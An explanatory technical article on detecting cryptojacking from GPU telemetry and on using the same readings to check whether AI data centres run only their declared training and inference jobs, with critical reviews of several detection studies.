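# Detecting cryptomining from GPU telemetry and checking the declared workloads of AI accelerators

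## Mining, AI jobs and the readings a GPU gives

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but the same parallel design suits cryptocurrency mining and artificial neural networks. The large GPUs in AI data centres, often called AI accelerators, are made mainly for neural networks. Sensors and counters in a running GPU produce telemetry, which consists of readings about the device's physical state and activity, such as its power draw, its clock speed and the share of time it was busy.

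An observer can often use these readings to work out what kind of program is running without seeing the program itself. Security teams use them to catch cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency on someone else's hardware without permission. More recently, researchers in AI governance have proposed using the same readings to check whether a data centre runs only the AI jobs it has declared. The two tasks share many methods, but they differ in who controls the machine and how much the observer has to establish.

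### Who wants to know, and why

In cryptojacking, the observer is the victim or a cloud provider whose machines somebody has turned to mining. The observer usually controls the hardware, has little reason to doubt its readings, and wants to know whether one particular kind of unwanted program is present. NVIDIA's *Anomalous Behavior Profiling with Forest Inference Library (FIL) Example* demonstrates one approach, passing logs of GPU readings to a trained classifier that marks each moment as mining or not mining. NVIDIA says it built the example because mining can drain a cluster's resources and resembles legitimate work, which makes it hard to spot.

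In the other case, the operator, the party that runs the accelerators, makes a declaration of which jobs run on which chips. A checker, who might be a cloud provider, a regulator or another state, then carries out a declaration check, which tests whether the evidence from a chip fits the declaration and rules out undeclared work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguishes two parties who might want to defeat such a check: a cloud tenant, who controls only the software on a rented machine, and the hardware's owner or operator, who controls all of its software and so might also falsify the readings.

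The demand for declarations comes from rules that would treat large training runs differently from everyday use of AI. Training creates a model or changes it, while inference runs a finished model to answer requests. A government worried about what the next model will be able to do therefore cares mostly about very large training runs. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025, required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part). A 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, which Rahman and Tajdari summarise, goes further and describes an international agreement that would monitor training above certain thresholds, and restrict or prohibit it, while allowing inference. Nobody could enforce such a rule without a way to distinguish training from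 inference. A tenant could also split one big run among several cloud providers to stay under a threshold, and the providers would notice only if each could recognise training on its own GPUs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why states might want to verify each other's AI development. A state may refuse to limit its own development if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same, since limiting only itself could leave it at a disadvantage. The paper divides verification into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. Large-scale means thousands of AI chips used over several months, so a hobbyist's graphics card is out of scope. The paper also warns that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and that confirming a run stayed under a set number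 of operations does not show that the limit was sensible.

In Rahman and Tajdari's mid-2026 account, all of this is still only proposed. The one legal duty they cite comes from the lapsed executive order, which required developers to report on their training runs but not to provide readings from their chips.

### The mining loop

Bitcoin and many smaller cryptocurrencies keep their ledger as a chain of blocks, and proof of work settles who may add the next block. The mining program takes the block header, a short piece of data that summarises the new transactions and points back to the previous block. It inserts a number, the nonce, and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. Then it compares the hash with a target. In symbols, the miner is looking for a nonce n such that

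H(header, n) < T

where H is the hash function and T the target. If the hash is too large, the program changes n and tries again.

With a 256-bit hash, each attempt succeeds with probability T/2²⁵⁶, so the expected number of attempts is 2²⁵⁶/T. A failed attempt does not show where to look next, so the program has no intermediate result to save or share and no input to wait for. When another miner finds a valid hash first, the program gets a new header and continues the same loop. The algorithm never requires a pause, though an intruder can slow the loop on purpose and lose income by doing so.

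This repetitive computation is the hash load, and the part of the GPU it strains depends on the currency. Bitcoin's algorithm is almost pure integer arithmetic, and specialised chips replaced GPUs for mining it long ago. Ethash, which Ethereum used until it gave up proof of work in 2022, repeatedly read scattered parts of a table several gigabytes in size, so it strained memory much more than the arithmetic units. Two steady mining loads can therefore give quite different readings.

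### Forward and backward passes

A neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a forward pass, the GPU processes the tokens layer by layer, multiplying by the weights and adding up the results, to predict the next token. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token.

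Inference consists only of forward passes. The GPU first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer token by token, reading the model's weights from memory again for each one, so memory speed usually limits how fast it can generate. Operators reduce this bottleneck by serving many users in one batch. The load still follows demand, and the GPU idles when requests stop arriving.

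Training adds a backward pass and a weight update. After the forward pass, the GPU compares the prediction with the correct token, then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. This backward pass takes about 4N operations per token, twice as many as the forward pass, which brings the total to about 6N. Rahman and Tajdari take this ratio from a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues. The GPU then updates the weights, which needs comparatively little arithmetic. When a run is spread over many GPUs, they also have to exchange results, typically at every step, so large training jobs tend to show a repeating pattern of activity.

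For a model with 70 billion parameters, the estimate gives 140 billion operations per token for inference and 420 billion for training. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold in the executive order. These planning estimates leave out some of the computation that long texts require. For models that activate only some of their parameters on each token, N must include only the active ones.

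Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, and they call this a constraint that no disguise can remove. But a GPU has a power limit, so the extra energy comes mostly from taking longer on each token, and a training job does not normally draw three times the watts of a busy inference job. To use the ratio directly, a checker would have to know how many tokens the job processed, and no GPU reading gives that number.

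### The nine basic readings

The standard way to read an NVIDIA GPU's telemetry is through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which the command-line tool nvidia-smi also uses. Rahman and Tajdari use nine of its readings, taken once per second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, processor clock, memory clock, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these readings, and collecting them does not measurably slow the job. None of them includes the model's weights or data, so they suit a checker who has promised to respect trade secrets.

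GPU utilisation is the reading people misunderstand most. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel (a program running on the GPU) was executing, over a sample period of between a sixth of a second and a second. 100% utilisation is therefore compatible with almost any arithmetic throughput. A GPU's arithmetic units are divided among streaming multiprocessors (SMs), of which NVIDIA's A100 has 108. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) points out that a job occupying one of the 108 can show up as 100% utilisation. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *GPU utilization* says that a single thread on a single SM is enough. Even when every SM is occupied, the kernels may be waiting for memory or for each other, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes. Utilisation can also rise with no job running, because some GPUs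 scrub their memory for errors while the driver starts up.

Memory utilisation is the percentage of time the GPU spent reading or writing its own memory, not how full that memory is. A separate reading, memory used, shows how much is allocated, but a program can reserve far more than it needs, and the driver may reserve some even when nothing is running. According to NVIDIA's nvidia-smi manual, on machines where the operating system manages GPU memory, memory also typically stays allocated after the program that used it has ended.

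The power reading comes from a sensor that covers the whole board, including memory, and is the most closely tied to physical work of the nine readings. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the standard call returns a one-second average on GPUs of the Ampere generation or newer, except those with GA100, the chip inside the A100. On GA100 and older models, it returns a momentary value. The same command therefore measures different things on an A100 and on its successor, the H100. One-second averages also blur short events. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found them too coarse to separate brief phases of inference, so it used NVML's running total of energy and subtracted the value at the start of a phase from the value at the end.

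The sensor may also miss much of a GPU's power use. Yang and Armour (2023), at Oxford, studied it because NVIDIA had documented it so thinly. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports their finding that nvidia-smi's power readings on recent GPUs sample only about 25% of the running time, and that energy figures based on them are too low. This would have little effect on measurements of steady hashing, because its power draw barely changes between samples, but it affects measurements of work that comes in bursts more.

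Temperature lags behind power, and it depends on the cooling and the room as much as on the job. In a sample readout from NVIDIA's mining example, power jumps from 69 to 270 watts between one row and the next as a job starts, while utilisation is still at 10%. Utilisation reaches 75% one row later, but temperature takes five rows to climb from 49 to 57 °C. Some GPUs report only how far they are below their maximum operating temperature. That number falls as the chip heats up, so a rising reading can mean heating on one model and cooling on another.

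The processor clock is the number of cycles the SMs run per second. The GPU constantly adjusts it for power, heat and load. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports swings of hundreds of megahertz several times a second under a single sustained kernel, and NVML gives the value at only one instant. A low clock has many possible causes. The chip may be too hot, an administrator may have capped its power, or it may belong to a synchronised group that has to keep pace with its slowest member. The memory clock usually varies less. In NVIDIA's sample readout, it stays at 7,000 MHz from idle to full load.

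PCIe traffic should distinguish a miner, which needs to exchange very little data with the rest of the computer, from a job that streams in large amounts. But NVML counts bytes over a window of only 20 milliseconds, so a monitor that polls once per second covers 2% of the time and can easily miss a burst. In large AI systems, much of the relevant traffic does not use PCIe. GPUs exchange data with one another over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster direct connection, and some newer machines also use a different type of link between the GPU and the main processor.

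### Finer counters on data-centre GPUs

Developers have tools that record what a kernel does in great detail, but these tools slow the job down. Rahman and Tajdari report that one of them, Nsight Compute, adds 1,200 to 5,300% to a job's running time, which rules it out for continuous monitoring. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) offers a set of hardware counters that give more detail than the nine basic readings and less than Nsight Compute, with little effect on performance.

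The most useful correction to GPU utilisation is SM activity. NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines it as the fraction of time in which an SM had at least one warp (a group of 32 threads) active, averaged over all SMs. The job on one SM out of 108 would score under 1%. A warp that is waiting for data still counts as active, and NVIDIA describes a value of 0.8 as necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the GPU. Other counters cover memory traffic, NVLink and the separate arithmetic units. These units include the tensor cores, which do the matrix multiplications that make up nearly all the arithmetic in modern AI. A conventional hash load does not use tensor cores. All these counters are averages over an interval, so a tensor activity of 20% may mean that a fifth of the chip was working all the time or that the whole chip was working a fifth of the time.

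Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVML itself has offered similar counters under the name GPM. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) compared them with power draw over four weeks on 52 machines with four H100s each. Power draw had a correlation of 0.79 with the utilisation figure from nvidia-smi, which shows only whether something is running, and 0.95 with GPM's SM utilisation, which shows how many SMs are at work.

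Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, estimate how much of its maximum arithmetic rate a GPU achieves. They multiply the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores are active by the ratio of the current clock to the maximum clock. A GPU whose tensor cores are active in half of all cycles, at 80% of its top clock, is running at about 40% of its peak. Training jobs on a collection of NVIDIA's large clusters averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, below the 35 to 50% that engineers consider healthy. In one job on 288 GPUs, the training software reported 54% of peak while the hardware counters gave 26%, because the software's formula miscounted the operations in an unusual model design. A declared throughput can therefore be wrong by a factor of two through an honest mistake, and a checker who treated every mismatch as evidence of a hidden job would have wrongly accused this team.

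Reading the finer counters through DCGM requires administrator rights. Some GPUs cannot collect all of them at once, and the values go blank whenever somebody pauses collection to run a developer's profiling tool.

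## How a detector recognises mining from GPU readings

A mining detector records a device's readings for a while, reduces them to a few numbers, such as the average load, and compares those numbers with the ones miners usually produce. It may use thresholds that a person has chosen, or a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to tell mining from other work. Ordinary antivirus software looks for harmful behaviour that a miner doesn't need, such as copying private files or taking control of the machine. In *SoK*, a survey of 42 papers on cryptojacking, Tekiner, Acar and colleagues (2021) explain that a miner only uses computing power and sends its results back to the attacker, so malware scanners commonly mistake it for a demanding but legitimate application.

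### Why repetition leaves a pattern

Because only the nonce changes between attempts at a proof of work, every attempt needs about the same amount of arithmetic and the same number of memory reads. Small differences average out over many attempts. If the work per attempt varies by 10% around its mean, and the attempts are independent, the total for n attempts varies by only 10%/√n, which is 0.01% for a million attempts. With many algorithms a GPU makes millions of attempts per second, so a reading taken once per second should barely move, whereas a game's load changes with the scene.

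The level at which the readings settle depends on the algorithm. Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, divide mining algorithms roughly into processor-heavy ones, such as Bitcoin's, and memory-heavy ones, such as Monero's. CryptoNight, the algorithm Monero once used, relied on the processor's L3 cache, which is fast on-chip memory. Its designers chose this to shut out specialised mining chips, according to Tekiner and colleagues. A CryptoNight miner should therefore strain the cache far more than a Bitcoin miner does, even if both keep the processor fully busy.

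Gangwal and colleagues tested the idea on the central processors (CPUs) of two laptops rather than GPUs. Their experiment shows the principle well and was larger than the GPU studies that followed. A CPU has hardware performance counters (HPCs), which count events such as completed instructions and failed cache lookups. The team recorded 28 kinds of event, a few of them counted by the operating system, ten times per second. They ran miners for 11 currencies, each with a different algorithm, and 11 other demanding tasks, including 3D rendering, video encoding, a Skype call, a Netflix film and a computer game. They recorded each program 50 times on each laptop, for 30 seconds each time.

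One recording holds 300 readings of 28 events, or 8,400 numbers. The team summarised each event with twelve statistics, such as its mean, variance and several quantiles, which left 336 numbers per recording. They trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote on the answer. It distinguished mining from other work with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. Five-second recordings gave nearly the same accuracy, as expected if the miner does the same thing every second. A second classifier correctly identified the currency being mined in almost 99% of cases.

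Litecoin mining's cache misses fluctuated more erratically than its other readings, while the Skype call varied most in how often the processor switched between tasks. An algorithm's signature therefore consists of which counters it affects and how each one fluctuates, so a detector that looks only for a constant load uses a small part of the signature.

Gangwal and colleagues also trained the classifier on one Bitcoin mining program and tested it on another by different developers. Accuracy stayed at about 99.7% or better, because every Bitcoin miner has to run the same hash function. The signature also worked on a second machine with the same processor. It was useless on a different processor, although both laptops had Intel chips of neighbouring generations. They reply that the number of processor models is finite and that somebody could record signatures for all of them. Somebody could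 also record a signature for a currency with a new algorithm, since the algorithm has to be public before anyone can mine the currency. In both cases, though, the detector has to be retrained before it works.

The test conditions were very favourable. The team restarted the computer before each recording, left out the start-up phase and recorded every program on its own. They also chose the test recordings at random from the full set, so for each one the classifier had already trained on about 45 other recordings of the same program on the same laptop. The near-perfect score shows that a classifier can tell apart 22 programs it has trained on. The task may also have been easy, since the classifier did about as well using only the 40% of its inputs ranked least important.

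### Thresholds for load and memory

Detectors for GPU mining came later, and there are few of them. In *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, Tanana (2024) found two earlier papers, one of which describes MagTracer, a sensor that picks up the card's magnetic field from outside. Tanana wanted a simpler detector that runs on an ordinary Windows PC and applies a short list of thresholds to GPU readings from nvidia-smi. Some miners go idle as soon as the user opens Windows Task Manager, and using nvidia-smi instead avoids this problem.

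The test machine had an NVIDIA 3060 graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Virtual machines handle GPUs poorly, so Tanana did not risk running live malware and instead used XMRig, an open-source mining program that criminals often install on other people's computers. Tanana set the thresholds using three XMRig configurations and three permitted programs: the 3D editor Blender, the game Elden Ring and FurMark, a benchmark that puts a graphics card under maximum stress. The readings were as follows.

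| Reading | XMRig miners | Permitted programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU load | about 92% on average, never below 85% | often just as high |
| Standard deviation of GPU load | below 3.1 | at least 4.7, except FurMark |
| GPU memory in use | at least 96% | below 79% on average |
| Main memory in use | 3.1 to 4.2 GB, nearly constant | usually varies |

High load alone could not separate the two groups, because games and 3D editors also keep a GPU busy. The second row measures steadiness. For n readings of the load u₁, …, uₙ with mean ū, the standard deviation is

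σ = √( ((u₁ − ū)² + … + (uₙ − ū)²) / n )

Tanana calls it the average quadratic deviation but doesn't give the interval between readings or the number of readings used. Anyone reusing the thresholds would need these details, because averaging over longer intervals smooths out short dips and makes every program look steadier.

In an invented example, a process's ten load readings are 93, 91, 92, 94, 90, 92, 93, 91, 92 and 92%. The mean is 92, and the squared differences from it add up to 12, so σ = √(12/10), or about 1.1, well below 3.1. The process also holds 11.7 of the card's 12 GB of memory (97.5%) and a constant 3.6 GB of main memory, so it fits the miners' column in every row. Tanana's program would alert the user and give the process's ID number, and the user would decide whether to end the process.

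The detector flagged all three miners that Tanana had used to set its thresholds and none of the three permitted programs. For a fairer test, Tanana used ten new XMRig configurations, collected from security websites and meant to imitate real attacks, and five new permitted programs. The detector flagged eight of the ten miners and one of the five permitted programs, the benchmark PassMark. With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97% for the detection rate and under 1% to 72% for the false-positive rate (the share of permitted activity wrongly flagged). These intervals also assume random sampling, which Tanana did not use.

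The two miners that escaped detection varied their load between 60 and 90%. If the readings of the miner in the invented trace were spread evenly over that range, its mean load would fall to 75% and its standard deviation would rise to about 8.7 percentage points. It would no longer meet either load test for mining, though its memory use would not change. Tanana thinks better-tuned thresholds could catch such miners, but tuning the steadiness threshold would not be enough, because 8.7 is well within the range for permitted programs. The detector would have to rely mostly on memory, or on some reading that Tanana did not use.

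Gangwal and colleagues played down this kind of evasion because an attacker wants to maximise profit and slowing the miner reduces the number of hashes it computes. But if the hash rate follows the load, going from 92 to 75% reduces income by only about 18%. Tekiner and colleagues point out that an attacker's revenue grows in proportion to the time the miner goes undetected. The slower miner would therefore earn more in total if it ran undetected for over 23% longer than the faster one, and a detector like Tanana's might never catch it.

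The mistakes on permitted programs have a different cause. FurMark and PassMark are benchmarks, which repeat a fixed, demanding task so that results are comparable between machines. FurMark's load was as high and steady as a miner's, and only its memory use distinguished it. PassMark resembled the miners in memory use as well. A steady, high load is therefore a sign of repeated work in general, not of hashing specifically.

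AI training could also be mistaken for mining, though none of Tanana's eight permitted programs was an AI job. A training run repeats one step thousands of times, and if its kernels run without gaps, GPU utilisation stays at 100%, with a standard deviation of zero. Engineers also tend to choose model and batch sizes that fill the GPU's memory. A well-run training job could therefore meet the thresholds for load, steadiness and GPU memory at once.

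Whether a miner reaches the memory threshold also depends on the card and the algorithm. A miner that uses one shared table of 5 GB, roughly what Ethash needed, would fill 42% of Tanana's card and about 6% of an AI accelerator with 80 GB. The detector would classify it as harmless on both. XMRig filled nearly all of the memory on the test machine, but Tanana does not say which currency or algorithm it was running.

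### Classifiers trained on GPU logs

A classifier can learn its own thresholds and combine more readings than a person could by hand. Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth (2023), in *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs*, started from CPU counters, as Gangwal and colleagues had. A consumer CPU can track only a few kinds of event at once, so they worked out which ones help detection most. Their detector recognised CPU mining with 96% accuracy, but it failed once the attacker moved the mining to the GPU, because the hash loop then runs entirely on the GPU and the CPU has little to do except start it and pass on new block headers.

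The team then added GPU readings, which Tanana lists as fan speed, temperature, power, memory utilisation and GPU utilisation. With these, the detection rate for GPU miners reached 99.86%, and the monitoring slowed the computer negligibly. This is the highest figure in the literature on GPU mining, but it comes from CPU counters and GPU readings combined, so a checker who receives only the GPU's telemetry cannot infer from it how well those readings would work by themselves.

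Tanana also objects to using fan speed and temperature as inputs. The two are closely linked, so temperature adds little to fan speed, and both depend on much besides the job, including the thermal paste under the card's cooler. In a data centre, fan speed may not be available, because many accelerators have no fan of their own and rely on the server's fans. A classifier trained to rely on fan speed would need retraining there.

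The mining-detection example in Morpheus, NVIDIA's security software, uses GPU logs and no CPU counters. The logs have 176 columns, and 18 of them are passed to the classifier. Nine of these change with the work the GPU is doing: memory used and memory free, GPU and memory utilisation, temperature, power, and the current graphics, processor and memory clocks. The other nine are limits and settings that hardly change while a job runs, such as the temperature at which the chip slows itself down, the clocks an administrator has requested and the highest clocks the card allows. The 18 columns do not include PCIe traffic, which should be low for a miner.

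The classifier is of a type called XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the readings, such as whether power is above a certain value, and ends in a positive or negative number. During training, the software builds the trees one after another and fits each new one to the errors that the earlier ones leave. For a row of readings x and K trees, the probability of mining is

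p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = f₁(x) + … + f_K(x)

If the trees' outputs sum to 2, p is 0.88. The example detector marks a row as mining when p exceeds 0.5, which happens whenever the sum is positive. It outputs true or false for each row, and in NVIDIA's sample the values switch from false to true and stay true.

The classifier processes each row separately. It cannot calculate a standard deviation over time, so it cannot directly detect that a load is steady. Instead, it recognises combinations of levels, such as a certain power draw with a certain memory utilisation. A miner could not avoid detection merely by varying its load, though it might go undetected while its readings were low. Temperature is the only input that carries some information about earlier load, because it lags behind power.

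NVIDIA's notes on the training data, *Morpheus Datasets*, describe 1,241 log entries, taken once per minute from a single Tesla V100 in NVIDIA's laboratory. That is less than 21 hours of readings from a GPU model released in 2017. Because the readings come from one card, the columns for its fixed limits each have only one value and cannot help the classifier, and the thresholds for power and memory fit only that card. A V100 draws at most about 300 watts and an H100 can draw 700, so a reading of 300 watts means full load on a V100 but less than half load on an H100. Gangwal and colleagues' signatures failed on a second processor, which suggests that the V100 classifier would also fail on newer accelerators without retraining.

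NVIDIA's example gives no error rates. Its sample run classifies 1,242 rows, almost exactly the size of the labelled set, so the clean switch from false to true may come from readings the classifier was trained on.

NVIDIA's *Morpheus Models* describes a classifier that separates cryptocurrency mining and other GPU malware from ordinary GPU work, and gives AI model training as an example of ordinary work. This makes it more relevant to data centres than Tanana's test with games and benchmarks. It also means that the classifier outputs "false" for any training job, regardless of who started it or what it trains.

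NVIDIA has also applied the idea in a product for data centres. According to its *Morpheus Integration*, the network security system UFM Cyber-AI can collect GPU counters and pass them to a random forest to detect mining. The classifier's filename contains "crypto_resnet". NVIDIA does not explain the name, but ResNet is an image-recognition network that engineers often use as a test job, so the classifier may have been trained to distinguish mining from ResNet in particular. If so, it would not have been trained on language models.

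### A mislabelled miner on the L40S

A classifier learns the signature of mining from examples labelled as mining, so wrong labels produce a wrong signature. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) is an unintended example. In it, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon propose attaching a small security chip directly to an AI chip to monitor the AI chip's counters and sensors for signs of an attack. To show that such signs exist, they recorded six workloads, four of which are relevant here, on NVIDIA L40S GPUs, sampling ten times per second for 300 seconds each.

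| Workload | GPU utilisation | Power | Processor clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0% | 45 W | 0 to 1,755 MHz |
| "Training" | 99.7% | 349 W | 1,478 MHz |
| "Inference" | 0% | below 90 W | 2,520 MHz |
| "Proxy miner" | 0% | 87 W | 2,422 MHz |

The utilisation counter rises whenever any kernel is running, and a hash loop is a kernel that runs almost without a break. Tanana's miners, which were real mining software, showed a load of about 92%. A GPU that is truly at 0% computes next to no hashes. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that raised power and very high clocks at zero utilisation form a distinct signature of mining, and with its explanation that mining code can drive the GPU's power and memory without raising the counter.

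The label is even harder to defend because the proxy miner ran the same matrix multiplication as the training job. The script that generated the workloads had no mining mode, so the authors ran it in training mode and labelled the resulting file "miner". They attribute the different readings to "divergent SM scheduling behavior" but do not say what in the code caused it. Some cryptocurrencies base their proof of work on matrix multiplication, but nothing in the paper suggests that the proxy computed such a proof.

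A simpler explanation is that the GPU had very little work during the miner recording. When a program opens a connection to a GPU, the clocks can rise from their idle level before any real work arrives, then stay near their maximum because the chip is far below its power limit. In the training recording, by contrast, the L40S ran at 349 of its permitted 350 watts and had to lower its clock to 1,478 MHz. If so, the high clock that the paper presents as a warning sign is a result of the light load. Either way, the recording cannot be evidence about hashing, because the program did not hash anything.

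The table also contradicts the claim that no legitimate job looks like this. The inference job showed zero utilisation, low power and an even higher clock than the miner. It repeatedly ran a small forward pass and then paused for 40 milliseconds, so the GPU was probably idle nearly all the time. Benda and colleagues separate it from the miner by PCIe traffic, since the GPU sent out 627 kilobytes per second during inference and 41 in the miner recording. That difference reflects how two short test scripts move their data. A real chatbot sends its answers as text, which takes up very little space, so this test might classify it as a miner.

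The study covers very few separate runs, programs and machines, and this matters more than how many values it recorded. The idle recording alone contains 59,660 values, but they all come from one five-minute run, with 20 readings taken ten times per second. More values from that run would not show whether the next run looks the same.

Checking the label would have been easy, because mining programs report how many hashes they compute per second, and a mining pool (a group of miners who share their rewards) confirms the valid results each member submits. Without such a record, the only evidence that a recording shows mining is a name in a file, and the script may have done something else.

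### From a clean test to a busy cluster

Small error rates add up when a detector runs continuously in a data centre. A detector that classifies each GPU every five seconds produces 17,280 results per GPU per day. If it were 99.9% accurate and its errors were independent, about 17 of those results would be wrong, or more than 17,000 a day across a cluster of 1,000 GPUs. An operator could suppress most false alarms by raising an alarm only after several positive results in a row. This would not help with a program like PassMark, which looks like a miner for as long as it runs.

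Mining is also likely to be rare compared with permitted work. Suppose a cluster runs 1,000 demanding jobs, ten of which are miners, and Tanana's detector keeps the rates from its small test. It would flag eight of the miners and 198 of the 990 permitted jobs, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. For only half of its alarms to be false at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 20% to 0.8%. The test's five permitted programs are far too few to show a rate that low. Even if a detector flagged none of 300 independent permitted jobs, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%.

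GPU readings are also messier on machines in normal use than in a laboratory. Gangwal and colleagues left out the start of every program, but a detector in use has to classify that phase too. In Benda and colleagues' recordings, the training job began on a cool chip at nearly 2,520 MHz, and for about the first 30 seconds its temperature and clock speed overlapped with those of the inference job. Other users' jobs can also distort the readings. In earlier runs on shared GPUs, Benda and colleagues recorded 99% utilisation on a card that should have been idle, because someone else's job was running on it. They solved this by reserving the GPU for themselves, which a cloud provider cannot do for every job it monitors.

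The most informative evidence would come from testing the detector on kinds of work or hardware that were absent from its training. Gangwal and colleagues' detector did well on held-out mining programs but failed on a held-out processor, and they never held out a type of permitted work. Tanana tried the thresholds on unfamiliar permitted programs, and one in five set off a false alarm. A convincing test for AI accelerators would train the detector on some GPU models and AI jobs and try it on others, including language models that run across many GPUs. Tanana's games and benchmarks fall far short of such a test, as does the bare matrix multiplication on the L40S, and NVIDIA does not say which AI models its V100 was training.

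Nearly all of these recordings also show one program at a time. An intruder on a busy cluster would often have to mine on a GPU that is already running someone else's job, and the readings would then reflect both jobs combined. Tanana leaves open whether the detector could still detect a miner running alongside a game, a 3D editor or an AI training run.

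## How lost throughput reveals a second job on the same GPU

When two programs share a GPU, they compete for its arithmetic units and memory, so each usually runs more slowly than it would alone. A drop in throughput, the amount of useful work a job completes per second, can therefore reveal a second program even when the GPU's readings combine the activity of both. For example, the owner of a video system can notice that it now processes half as many frames per second without knowing any miner's signature.

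### A video job with company

In *GPU in the Blind Spot*, Puspa and Chowdhury (2025) tested how cryptomining affects traffic-camera software running on the same GPU. They ran YOLOv8, a neural network that finds objects such as cars and pedestrians, on several video streams at once, using an NVIDIA RTX 2060 graphics card. Then they started T-Rex, a mining program, in the background. The frame rate fell by 50% and the card's power draw rose by up to 90%.

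The rise in power shows how much of the card the video job had left unused. A standard RTX 2060 has a power limit of about 160 watts, so a job that leaves room for a 90% increase can hardly draw more than 84 watts. If a training job already keeps an accelerator near its power limit, a miner would barely change the power reading and would mainly reduce the training job's throughput.

Puspa and Chowdhury also trained several small classifiers to detect the miner from the GPU's telemetry. They report high scores for all of them, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPU Vulnerabilities Threaten Intelligent Transport Systems*, a news summary of the study, gives an accuracy of 100% for all four types, from a linear model to a neural network. But the test involved one GPU, one video pipeline and one miner, so the classifiers only had to tell whether the miner was running, and the card drew far more power when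 it was. If the two ranges of power did not overlap, a single threshold would also have scored 100%, but it would have flagged an operator who legitimately added more cameras. To show that the classifiers can distinguish mining from other heavy workloads, a test would have to include permitted jobs that make the card work just as hard.

A classifier that identifies programs from hardware readings can become much less accurate when other programs share the machine. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a classifier used readings such as temperature, clock speed and GPU power to identify which of eight programs was running. It reached an F1 score of 0.958. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 1. When other programs competed for the processor and the GPU, the score for the four programs that ran on the GPU fell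 to 0.582.

A second study, *Hidden Risks of Unmonitored GPUs in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Puspa and Chowdhury, 2026), tracked the frame rate of a video job over 500 seconds, using footage from a traffic camera on the Clemson University campus and a newer card, the RTX 4060. On its own, the video job processed about 119 frames per second. As soon as a second job started, the rate fell to about 31, and it stayed there until the second job ended. GPU utilisation rose from a moderate level to nearly 100%, but nothing crashed and no error appeared. The temperature rose from 34 °C to 73–74 °C, but the second job did not cause the whole rise, because the 34 °C reading was taken at the start of the recording, before the video job had warmed the chip.

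The second job in this study was a generic program that kept launching demanding computations, not a miner, and Puspa and Chowdhury did not train a detector to find it. The study therefore measures the harm an unwanted job can do but gives no detection rate for mining.

If q₀ is a job's throughput when it runs alone and q is its current throughput, the share it has lost is

L = 1 − q/q₀

For the RTX 4060, L = 1 − 31/119, or about 74%. L measures how much two jobs interfere with each other, not the second job's share of the work. The video job had left the GPU partly idle, so the second job could use that spare capacity as well as the capacity it took from the video job. A program that ran only when the GPU was otherwise idle could do a lot of work and make the video job lose very few frames.

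The recorded footage also made the loss easier to see. A computer can process a recording as fast as its hardware allows, but a live camera delivers frames at a fixed rate, so a system with enough spare capacity could run a miner without any drop in its frame rate.

### From frames to steps and tokens

In AI training, the time per step is the closest equivalent to the frame rate. Each step normally processes the same number of tokens, so its duration should stay fairly constant. If a step of 4 million tokens takes 10 seconds when the job runs alone and 13 seconds today, throughput has fallen from 400,000 to about 308,000 tokens per second, a loss of 23%.

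Large training runs are especially sensitive to this kind of interference, because at every step all the GPUs wait for the slowest one. A miner that halved the speed of one GPU out of a thousand could nearly double the step time of the whole run. An overheating chip or a bad cable can have the same effect, so a slow step does not point to mining in particular. But it wastes so much GPU time that the engineers would probably look for the cause.

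For inference, the equivalent is the number of tokens served per second, which is harder to interpret because it changes with demand. A chatbot, for example, serves fewer tokens when its users are asleep. A better measure is the time the GPU needs per token for a given model, batch size and prompt length. If that time rises, something else may be using the GPU.

All these comparisons need a baseline from a time when the job had the GPU to itself. If a miner was present from the first day, its effect is part of the baseline and no loss appears. Software updates also change the speed of an AI job, sometimes by more than a small miner would, so each update requires a new baseline.

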